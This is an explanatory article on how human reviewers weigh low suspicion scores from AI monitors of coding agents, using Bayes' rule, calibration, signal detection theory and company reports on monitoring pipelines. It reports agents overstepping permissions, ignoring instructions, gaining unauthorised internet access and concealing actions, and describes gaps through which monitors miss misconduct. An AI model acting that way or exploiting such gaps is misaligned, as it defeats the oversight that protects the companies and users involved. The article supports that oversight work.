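# How human reviewers act on low suspicion scores from AI monitoring systems

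## What a suspicion score is and what a reviewer does with it

AI companies give a growing share of their internal work, including software engineering, safety research and the training of new models, to AI agents. These are language models that carry out tasks step by step with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Staff couldn't read everything the agents do, so the companies use other AI models, called monitors, to give each record of the agents' work a suspicion score. Human reviewers look at some of the records with the highest scores and decide what to do, sometimes based on a fairly low score.

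Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a deployment script that keeps failing. During the repair, the agent changes a permission setting. The script and the agent run under the same account, so both can now write to a folder that used to be off limits. The script now works. The monitor gives the session a suspicion score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a reviewer has a few minutes to examine it. The repair may have required the change, or the agent may have taken access that nobody granted. The reviewer can dismiss the case, look further, or escalate it, which means passing it on for fuller investigation or action.

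Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case of this kind from inside the company. Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch.

### From the agent to the reviewer

A monitor reads a transcript of the agent's work. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says a transcript usually contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary and its tool calls. One transcript can fill dozens of pages. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that reading transcripts by hand can take a prohibitive amount of time and recommends AI tools for the job.

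*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how monitors flag suspicious transcripts and human reviewers examine them, judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. Monitors flag a transcript when the transcript's suspicion score passes a threshold that the company picked.

Transcripts that cross that threshold may be filtered further before a person sees them. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its monitors flag 0.3% to 1.2% of monitored internal traffic, depending on the monitor. For one type of monitor, a second filter then discards 95% of the flags. A summarising tool picks out the most worrying of the remaining flags, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. When staff slipped five transcripts from an attack exercise into a day's traffic, the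 pipeline surfaced four. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which the model had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline.

All this happens after the agent has acted, so GovAI calls it offline monitoring. The alternative is to check an action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command, and users approve 97% of those prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier makes these decisions instead. The default rules block an agent from modifying its own permission configuration, so they might have stopped a change like the one to the deployment script.

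In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent gets the refusal back and looks for another route. In offline review, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, while a wrongly dismissed case leaves the change in place. Anthropic's risk report treats offline review as unsuitable where the damage cannot be undone. The reviewer looking at the 0.2 score can still reverse the setting, check what the agent did with its new access, and search for similar sessions.

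### What the 0.2 means

A score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of misconduct only if the score is calibrated, so that about 20% of all transcripts that get 0.2 turn out to be bad. Scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, though it is natural to read them as probabilities. A real 20% chance would be alarming for unauthorised changes to permissions, and few reviewers would want to let such a case pass.

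The monitor prompt in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) requests a score from 0 to 100 and suggests treating it as the probability that the assistant has behaved inappropriately. But the prompt also defines 50 as having no idea either way. These instructions conflict when misconduct is rare, as it is where companies use monitors, because a calibrated monitor with no idea either way would return a score close to the overall rate of misconduct, far below 50. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) separates suspicion from probability. Its monitor returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the agent is very likely breaking a rule, and a different component forecasts a probability from 0 to 100, so a suspicion score of 2 does not mean a 20% probability.

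Language models are also uneven at this sort of task. Most of the models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) were miscalibrated when they expressed likelihoods. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with a mean calibration score of 0.96, while two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70. The test concerned risk communication, not monitoring, so it shows that good calibration is possible but not that any given monitor has it. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) studies models that grade other models' output, which is closer to a monitor's job. These graders tend to give certain scores more often than others whatever the input, and earlier work reviewed in the paper found that scores shift with small details such as the order of the scoring rubric.

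A company can test calibration by taking a sample of transcripts that scored 0.2 and checking how many are bad. This takes labour, and the sample has to come from live traffic, because scores that are calibrated on a test set in which half the transcripts are bad will be much too high on traffic where only one in a thousand is.

A transcript that scores only 0.2 can still reach a reviewer, often because the threshold is set by how much people can read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a set-up from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which only 2% of agent runs could go to expensive human review. If nearly all runs score 0.05 or less, one that scores 0.2 may be well within the top 2%. The reviewer can infer from such a flag that the transcript ranks high relative to the others, but not how many of the high-ranking transcripts are bad.

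### Ten bad transcripts in ten thousand

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain real misconduct, and flags 90% of those 10 and 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that are bad, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 90%. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that it doesn't flag, here 10%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors on permission violations among other things, reports the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that the monitor flags, here 1%. The positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 9 out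 of 109, or about 8%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) writes the last quantity as a formula, an application of Bayes' rule. With π for the base rate:

PPV = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The table's numbers give 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083. Before the flag, the probability of misconduct (the prior) is the base rate of 0.1%. After the flag, the probability (the posterior) is 8.3%. The flag makes misconduct about eighty times more probable, but eleven flags in twelve are still false alarms. A reviewer could take the queue seriously because of the increase or discount it because of the false alarms.

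The 1% false positive rate is in line with the flag rates that Anthropic reports. The base rate is an assumption, and the share of alerts that are true depends heavily on it. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that about 60% of its best monitor's alerts are true, given a sensitivity of 95.4%, a false positive rate of 5.6% and a base rate of 8.1% that the paper calls realistic. At the table's base rate of 0.1%, under 2% of the same monitor's alerts would be true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that benchmarks generally contain a far larger share of bad cases than any live deployment.

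Weaker detectors do even worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that ranks attacks above harmless runs quite well. Yet when 2% of runs are attacks, it produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and when 0.1% are attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts are true. In real searches, true cases can be even rarer. After models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and the search found the four incidents the company already knew about.

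A single false positive rate also hides variation among the good transcripts. The same detector of hijacked agents flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the harmless runs chosen as hard to classify. This matters for the deployment script because plenty of legitimate work involves changing permissions and looks much like the illegitimate kind. A flag on such a session may well deserve less weight than the queue's average of 8%, and a reviewer who knows the codebase may sense this without calculating it.

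### Telling cases apart and being ready to act

Someone who dismissed all 109 flags unread would be right 92% of the time and would catch nothing. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to describe a reviewer, or a monitor. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering, splits performance into two parts. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well an observer can tell bad cases from good ones. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence the observer demands before calling a case bad. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity" too, which invites confusion with the 90% above.)

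Both come from the hit rate H, which is the share of bad cases called bad, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the share of good cases called bad. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that the evidence from good and bad cases forms two bell curves of equal width:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the monitor in the table, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d′ is about 3.6 and c is about 0.52. A positive c means the observer is cautious about saying "bad".

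Moving the threshold doesn't change the monitor's discriminability, which is how well it tells good transcripts from bad ones. If the company lowers the threshold until the monitor flags 5% of good transcripts, it catches nearly all ten bad ones but also raises some 500 false flags, and the positive predictive value drops to about 2%. If the company raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.1% of good transcripts, it catches seven of the ten bad ones with 10 false flags, and about 41% of flags are true.

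In practice, changing a system tends to move both quantities. Auto mode's quick filter, used alone, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of a set of real cases in which Claude overstepped. Adding a slower check with written-out reasoning lowers the first figure to 0.4% but raises the second to 17%. By the formulas, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from about −0.07 to 0.85. The combined system separates harmless actions from real cases better, but it misses more real cases because it requires much more evidence before blocking an action. These values are rough because the set contains only 52 cases.

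The same split applies to people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a signal detection task and points out that overseers need cues they can access in time. If a summary leaves out what the agent did with its new permission, even a careful reviewer can't use that information to tell a bad case from a harmless one. Another reviewer might see the relevant line and find it odd, but still dismiss the case because oddness alone doesn't meet their threshold for acting. The two reviewers would leave identical records, but better transcripts or more time might help the first, while the second needs a different rule about when to act. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws this distinction for language models that oversee other models' work. A long, rigorous-looking record of steps could make errors harder to spot, or it could make the overseer more willing to reject everything.

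Companies can set the criterion for acting in a policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes arrangements in which a highest-priority alert pages several teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, so they should pause even if they are unsure. A reviewer who is unsure about a transcript scored 0.2 in an ordinary queue is more likely to dismiss it.

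### Trust in the transcript and trust in the model

A reviewer can have two kinds of prior. One is how probable misconduct is in a particular transcript before seeing the score, given the task, the setting and the kind of action. The other is how probable it is that the model as a whole has goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview contains a belief of each kind. It states a "moderately strong prior belief" that training would not produce a model with coherent misaligned goals. It also estimates that fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs involved dishonesty about, or concealment of, actions taken to get round an obstacle. That estimate comes from the monitoring pipeline itself, so it leaves out whatever the monitors missed.

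The belief that a model is well aligned does not justify the belief that the permission change is fine, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it with planted instructions, or it is misaligned and pursuing a goal of its own. Confidence in the model's goals is mainly relevant to the last. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but found that it occasionally ignored instructions in order to get past a technical obstacle.

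Beliefs about a model also change. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Such a revision should slightly raise a reviewer's prior suspicion of every transcript, but it isn't enough to decide whether any particular transcript shows misalignment.

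A reviewer who lets a weak flag go may not get another chance to catch a misaligned model, especially one that rarely attacks. Anthropic makes a version of the argument that a misaligned model would give itself away again. Suppose a model attacks at random, independently on each of many opportunities, at the rate that maximises its chance of attacking exactly once. It will still attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. But much of that 63% consists of cases in which the model never attacks. When it does attack, it attacks only once in about 58% of cases, so the reviewer gets a single chance to catch it. The argument is stronger for models that attack more often, because reviewers get more chances.

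A reviewer's prior dominates a modest score if the reviewer had already made up their mind about the agent or about permission changes, and so would have made the same decision at 0.05 as at 0.2. This can be reasonable when the score barely separates good behavior from bad, because such a score should barely change anyone's belief. How much a belief must change before action is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Letting the prior dominate is wrong when the score is informative and the reviewer's trust rests on little more than a run of earlier false alarms.

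At least one published case suggests that the worry is practical. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that human reviewers dismissed some monitor flags as false positives, and that flawed training environments stayed in use too long. Those flags concerned training environments, not transcripts of agents at work, and the company does not report what scores the reviewers saw or what they believed beforehand. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call the cognitive and social properties of such human judgements "strikingly under-examined". GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate, out of those that reach human review. That figure would measure the reviewers as well as the monitors, and breaking it down by score would answer much of the question of how reviewers act on low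 scores.

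## What a low score should change, in theory

An ideal reviewer would first use Bayes' rule to combine the prior probability of misconduct with the evidence from a weak flag, then use decision theory to choose a response based on the resulting probability and how bad each possible mistake would be. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where doctors face a similar problem with ambiguous test results, and from engineering research on alarms.

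### One flag, three priors

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of misconduct are the probability that a transcript is bad divided by the probability that it is good, so a 20% probability means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. For a flagged transcript, with the vertical bar standing for "given", the rule reads:

P(bad | flag) = P(flag | bad) × P(bad) / P(flag)

P(good | flag) = P(flag | good) × P(good) / P(flag)

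Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(flag) and leaves the odds form:

P(bad | flag) / P(good | flag) = [P(bad) / P(good)] × [P(flag | bad) / P(flag | good)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up in bad cases than in good ones. The monitor in the earlier table flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of good ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. It changes prior odds of 1 to 999 into 90 to 999, which is the 8.3% probability calculated before.

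The likelihood ratio of 90 is an average over all the scores that pass the threshold. A score of 0.2 has its own ratio, which is the share of bad transcripts that score about 0.2 divided by the share of good transcripts that do. Scores that only just pass, such as this one, usually have a ratio well below the average. Suppose the ratio for 0.2 is 20, and three reviewers with different priors see the same flag.

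| Prior | Posterior after the flag | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 0.1 |

All three reviewers updated correctly, each multiplying the odds of misconduct by 20 after the flag. Yet one now puts the probability at about one in 50,000, and another at about one in six. The last column becomes relevant once costs are considered.

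### When a flag is worth opening

A reviewer doesn't need to believe a transcript is probably bad before opening it. Elkan makes the general point in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) with the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

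Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, works out the medical version from expected costs. Translated to monitoring, let p be the probability of misconduct after the flag, B the cost of missing a bad case and C the cost of a needless review. Dismissing the flag has an expected cost of pB, and opening it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Opening is cheaper when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

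p > C / (B + C)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for opening a flag is a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The reviewer whose prior was one in a million should leave the flag unopened, and the other two should open it. Their decisions differ only because their priors do, since all three saw the same evidence and weigh the two errors the same way.

Of the three cases, the flag changes what a reviewer should do only at a prior of 1 in 10,000, where it raises the probability above the threshold for opening the transcript. At 1 in 100, the transcript was worth opening before any flag, and only a clearly reassuring score, with a ratio below 0.1, would change that. At one in a million, the evidence would have to be fifty times stronger to justify opening it. A prior can therefore legitimately determine the decision if it is so far from the threshold that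 no score the monitor is likely to give would move the probability across it.

With a likelihood ratio of 20, the break-even prior is about 1 in 20,000. Reviewers can't easily tell from experience whether the true rate of bad transcripts is above or below that. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week for a year and finds nothing wrong can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.12%. The true rate could still be one in a thousand or one in a million. Anthropic estimated that fewer than 0.0002% of Mythos Preview's outputs involved one kind of dishonesty. That figure is near the lowest prior in the table, but it counts outputs, and a transcript can contain many outputs.

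The costs are just as uncertain. B should be the loss that a review would prevent, which may be less than the whole loss. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an article on medical prediction, gives an example in which an undetected disease costs 95, a detected and treated one costs 15, and a needless intervention costs 5. Detection saves 80, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9%. In offline review, the agent has already acted. If it has copied the files from the newly opened folder to somewhere outside the company, resetting the permission prevents very little of the loss.

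A miss also does more harm in some cases than in others. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 34%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. Similarly, a permission change that exposes customers' records should have a lower threshold than one that exposes a folder of test images, even if both sessions score 0.2.

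*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns against a subtler mistake, counting the same consideration in both the probability and the loss. Its example is a disease that doctors define by the very outcome the treatment should prevent. A reviewer would do something similar by judging that the permission change is probably not misconduct because no harm seems likely, and then lowering the estimated loss from a miss for the same reason. The paper also reports that doctors have made little use of threshold models, whose thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. It offers two possible explanations, that people don't simply weigh expected losses and that the modellers left out what the decision-maker values.

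If missing a bad case is 1,000 times as bad as reviewing a flag, the break-even threshold is 0.1%. This may also seem implausible, since it means opening 1,000 flags to find one bad case. A reviewer who finds it absurd may have good reasons to think that a miss is less harmful than the ratio assumes, or that a review is more burdensome, and it would be useful to say which.

### What "20%" is evidence of

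In practice, the reviewer sees a score, not the likelihood ratio assumed so far. If the score looks like a probability, the reviewer can't convert it to a likelihood ratio without knowing which cases the monitor was calibrated on.

Suppose a developer calibrated the monitor on a test set in which half the transcripts were bad. Among the transcripts that scored 20%, one in five was bad. A score of 20% therefore lowers the odds that a transcript is bad from 1:1 to 1:4. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.25, so the score is evidence that the transcript is not bad. If only 1% of the test set was bad, the same score raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:4. The likelihood ratio is then about 25, so the score is evidence that the transcript is bad.

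| Share of bad transcripts where the monitor was calibrated | Likelihood ratio of a 20% score | Probability of misconduct if 0.1% of live transcripts are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.025% |
| 1% | 25 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 250 | 20% |

With an action threshold of 0.1%, a reviewer should dismiss the transcript in the top row and open the other two.

The last column uses an old, simple correction, which divides the score's odds by the odds of misconduct where the monitor was calibrated, then multiplies by the odds where it now works. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker call it well known in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They give the example of medical case-control studies, which recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so a classifier trained on them is calibrated to a population in which half the people are sick. Flores, Smith and colleagues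 (2025) say in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers of medical AI often deliberately train on a more even mix of cases than doctors will meet. Tests of AI monitors tend to use such mixes too. The *Spilling the Beans* prompt, in which 50 means no idea either way, in effect sets a prior of one half, so a score of 20 would be mildly reassuring if taken literally.

If the live base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate it from the scores. Their method starts with the base rate in the training data, corrects all the new scores for that estimate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing much. They tested it on a neural network trained on artificial data split evenly between two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the uncorrected network classified 90.1% correctly.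 Correcting the scores with the true base rate raised this to 94.0%, and using the estimated rate raised it to 93.6%.

However, the estimate was 14.7% when the true rate was 10%, the lowest in that experiment. An error of a few percentage points did little harm there, but it would be much larger than a true rate of 0.1%. For rare misconduct, the hand-checked sample of live transcripts described earlier is a better guide.

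The correction also assumes that good cases look the same in the test set and live traffic, as do bad ones, and that only their proportions differ. This assumption can easily fail in monitoring. The detector of hijacked agents described earlier raised false alarms about three times as often on hard harmless runs as on ordinary ones. If a test set contains mostly easy harmless sessions but live traffic includes many legitimate permission changes, a 20% score will be weaker evidence than the formula implies, even with the right base rate.

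The reviewer may not need the exact probability. Flores and colleagues point out that, for a decision with one fixed threshold, a score only has to put cases on the correct side of it. If the threshold is 0.1%, a reviewer should open a flag scored 20% whether the true probability is 20% or 2.4%, but not if it is 0.025%. Good calibration isn't enough, because, as Flores and colleagues note, a forecast that gives every case the average rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling cases apart.

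### Counting the base rate twice

A reviewer who has learned about base rates can make the opposite error. If the company calibrated its monitor on live traffic, a fifth of the transcripts that score 20% do contain misconduct. But the reviewer may reason that misconduct occurs in only about one case in a thousand, so a score of 20% is probably a false alarm.

But the 20% already takes that rarity into account. Getting from 0.1% to 20% requires a likelihood ratio of 250, so the monitor must have found something quite unusual. A reviewer who multiplies the score's odds of 1 to 4 by the prior odds of 1 to 999 counts the rarity twice and gets 0.025%, which is 800 times too low and well under the threshold for opening the flag. If the 20% comes from a test set in which half the cases are bad, taking it at face value gives an estimate that is 800 times too high.

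Taking the score at face value looks naive, while discounting it because misbehaviour is rare looks like sound statistical judgement, but either can be a mistake. Discounting is right if the monitor was calibrated on a balanced test set, which a reviewer can't tell from the score alone.

Even with a well-calibrated score, the reviewer may know things the monitor didn't. If the engineer confirms having approved the permission change in a meeting, that is new evidence and should lower the odds of misconduct. General trust in the agent shouldn't lower them further if it is based on the low rate of misconduct in past traffic, because calibration on that traffic already accounts for that rate. Trust based on other evidence can lower the odds. For example, if a recent change to the agent's training made misconduct ten times rarer, the reviewer should divide the odds by ten. A 20% score would then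 mean about a 2.4% chance of misconduct, which is still far above 0.1%.

The monitor could avoid the problem by reporting likelihood ratios and leaving someone else to apply the base rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes this as common practice in speaker verification, the task of checking whether a recording is of a particular person. Developers of those systems usually don't know how often the claimed identity will be true, so they train the system to output the likelihood ratio directly. An AI monitor that worked like this would report that a transcript's features are, say, 25 times more common in bad sessions than in good ones. The reviewer would then apply the base rate once, and everyone would know who had applied it.

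### When to look further

A reviewer who has opened a flag can dismiss the case, investigate it, or escalate it straight away. Doctors face the same choice when they can send a patient home, order a test or start treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two.

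A test has value only if its result could change the decision. If disease is very unlikely, treatment may be unjustified even after a positive result, and if disease is very likely, the doctor would treat even after a negative one.

Kohn's formulas for the two thresholds carry over directly. Let T be the cost of an investigation, B the cost of missing a bad case as before, and C now the cost of escalating a good one. Sensitivity and FPR, the false positive rate, here describe the investigation instead of the monitor. Setting the expected cost of investigating equal to that of dismissing gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to that of escalating gives the upper one:

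Lower threshold = (FPR × C + T) / (sensitivity × B + FPR × C)

Upper threshold = ((1 − FPR) × C − T) / ((1 − sensitivity) × B + (1 − FPR) × C)

Suppose that the loss is 1 unit for an investigation, 50 for a needless escalation and 1,000 for a miss, and that an investigation correctly identifies 90% of bad cases and wrongly finds misconduct in 5% of good ones. The lower threshold is then about 0.4% and the upper one about 32%. A true 20% chance of misconduct and the 8.3% chance for the average flag in the earlier example both fall between them, so the reviewer should investigate both. The fact that 20% is too low to escalate is therefore no reason to dismiss a case.

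The lower threshold is above the 0.1% calculated earlier because that calculation assumed a perfect investigation. An imperfect one misses some of what it is meant to find, and it sometimes leads to a needless escalation, which on these figures adds 2.5 units to the expected loss from investigating a good case. This changes the answer for the reviewer whose prior was 1 in 10,000. At 0.2%, the flag was worth investigating when a review settled the matter, but it no longer is.

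On these figures, the middle range disappears if an investigation counts as a loss of more than about 40 units. The reviewer should then dismiss below a probability of 50/1,050, or 4.8%, and escalate above it. A very quick investigation widens the range at both ends. Asking the engineer whether the agent needed write access to that folder takes a minute, so it can be worthwhile at probabilities too low to justify an afternoon of reading logs. If escalating does little harm, the upper threshold is lower. OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt makes sense if a pause does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.

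### Reading a transcript after an alarm

A reviewer must also combine the flag with their own impression of the transcript. The signal detection theory in the previous section covers this case too, with the monitor and the reviewer as two detectors in a row.

The standard account is the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, explain how it works. The human sees the automated aid's output first, then chooses a response criterion based on it. After an alarm, the human should accept weaker evidence that something is wrong, and when there is no alarm, they should require stronger evidence.

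Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the size of the shift. They express the criterion as β, the likelihood ratio that the human's own evidence has to exceed:

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × P(good | aid's output) / P(bad | aid's output)

With the costs just used, the first factor is 50/1,000, or 0.05. In the earlier table, the odds that a flagged transcript is good are about 11 to 1, so β is about 0.56. For an unflagged transcript, the odds are about 9,890 to 1, so β is about 490. If a reviewer notices a line that is ten times more common in bad sessions than in good ones, they should escalate a flagged transcript, because 10 is well above 0.56, but not an unflagged one pulled for a random audit, because 10 is far below 490.

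When β is below 1 after a flag, the reviewer should escalate even if the transcript looks slightly more like a good session than a bad one. To dismiss the flag correctly, the reviewer must find positive signs of innocence in the transcript, such as an instruction that called for the change, because failing to find anything wrong may not be enough.

If the reviewer's discriminability is 2 and their evidence is independent of the monitor's, a reviewer using this criterion escalates about 90% of the bad flagged transcripts and 24% of the good ones. The 109 flags in the earlier example lead to about 32 escalations, 8 of which are bad transcripts. The share of bad transcripts rises from 8% to 25%, but the reviewer misses one of the nine that the monitor caught.

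The supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the hit rate of the pair as a whole:

Pair's hit rate = monitor's hit rate × reviewer's hit rate after a flag + (1 − monitor's hit rate) × reviewer's hit rate without a flag

If nobody reads unflagged transcripts, the last term is zero. The monitor and reviewer together then catch 0.9 × 0.9, or about 81%, of bad cases, and even a perfect reviewer could not raise that above the 90% that the monitor flags. The reviewer helps by removing false alarms.

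Meyer and Kuchar also calculate how much two detectors can gain from working together. When the aid gives only a yes or a no and each has a d′ of 1, the pair reaches about 1.3 at best. If the aid passed on its full score, the pair could reach 1.41. When the aid has a d′ of 2 and the human has 1, the pair reaches only 2.06. If their abilities are very different, the pair does little better than its stronger member alone, and a small error in how much the human trusts the aid is enough to erase the gain. The pair does worse than the human alone if the human relies too much on a weak aid, and worse than the aid alone if the human relies too little on a strong one. The monitor in the example has a d′ of 3.6 against the reviewer's assumed 2, so the greater risk is that the reviewer overrules it too often.

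*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Weighing an aid's advice case by case helps only if the user can recognise when the aid or the user is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the user would do better to accept the advice routinely or ignore it routinely. This result comes from a simple probability model that the paper doesn't present as realistic, but it suggests that a reviewer who knows which legitimate tasks set off the monitor adds something valuable, while one who only has a feel for whether a case "looks fine" may add little.

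All these calculations treat the reviewer's evidence as independent of the monitor's, which it seldom is. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated alarm and a human operator as two noisy, partly correlated channels. A reviewer and an AI monitor read the same transcript, which often includes the agent's own explanation of what it did. If the permission change caused the flag, a reviewer who then finds the change suspicious is mostly relying on the same evidence as the monitor. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would count that evidence twice. The reviewer adds most by checking information the monitor had no access to, such as the access logs or what the engineer meant by the request.

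Sorkin and Woods also found that designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone, and that this is not the best setting for the alarm and human together. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary of the same analysis in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, the pair may outperform the human alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. A sensitive monitor that performs very well when evaluated alone could therefore work poorly with a busy reviewer, which matters for choosing thresholds when staff are few.

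Meyer and Kuchar also assume that the human and the system weigh misses against needless escalations in the same way. A reviewer who has to apologise for each needless escalation, and who will probably never hear about a miss, has a higher β than the company would want, and this can be rational. Bartlett and McCarley note that even without such incentives, people in experiments tend to move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

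### Several weak flags

A flag that is too weak to act on can still count later, because the posterior after one piece of evidence is the prior for the next. This applies when the suspicion is about an agent as a whole, such as that someone has hijacked it with planted instructions that persist from session to session. If the prior probability of a hijacking is 1 in 10,000 and three of the agent's sessions each raise an independent flag with a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability rises to about 44%.

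| Flags | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 44% |

Given the costs and thresholds in the investigation example, a reviewer should dismiss the case after one flag, investigate after two and escalate immediately after three. But if three reviewers each see only one of the flags and start from 1 in 10,000, each will correctly calculate a probability of 0.2% and dismiss the case, and nobody will calculate the 44% that the three flags together imply. A company that wants weak flags to add up has to keep a record of the dismissed ones and show it to whoever reviews the next one.

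However, the flags must bear on the same suspicion. If any misconduct in a session would be a separate slip, such as an honest mistake in a shell command, the reviewer can infer little about Tuesday's session from a flag on Monday's.

They must also be independent, meaning that a false alarm in one session doesn't make one in the next more likely. Suppose the monitor flags 20% of a compromised agent's sessions and 1% of a harmless agent's, which gives the ratio of 20. But this agent repairs deployment scripts every night, which legitimately involves changing permissions. Once the monitor has flagged one of these sessions, it will flag the next perhaps 50% of the time if the agent is harmless and 60% if it's compromised. The second and third flags then each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The combined ratio is about 29 instead of 8,000, and the probability stays at 0.3%.

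The same difficulty arises when three monitors flag the same transcript, especially if they run on the same underlying model and misread the same kinds of session. Elkan describes a similar error in naive Bayesian classifiers, which multiply the evidence from each feature of a case as if the features were independent. The resulting probabilities tend to be far too close to 0 or 1, but the classifiers usually still rank cases in about the right order. Elkan advises keeping the ranking and finding the threshold by experiment. A company could likewise rank agents by their accumulated flags, then check a sample to learn how many flags it takes before an investigation usually finds something.

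Sessions that raised no flag are also evidence. Three flags in three sessions are much stronger evidence of compromise than three flags in 300. At a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless agent would collect about three flags in 300 sessions, while an agent compromised in the way just described would collect about 60.

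## Studies of people reviewing AI agents

Most public information about how people review AI agents comes from the companies that employ the reviewers, especially Anthropic. There are also two experiments, one that tested a single human auditor and one that used simulated reviewers.

### How much people read

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a monitor that raised about 10,000 flags a week on the company's own use of Claude Code. A classifier then removed flags with common innocent explanations, and another tool summarised the rest. A researcher in AI control, the field that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

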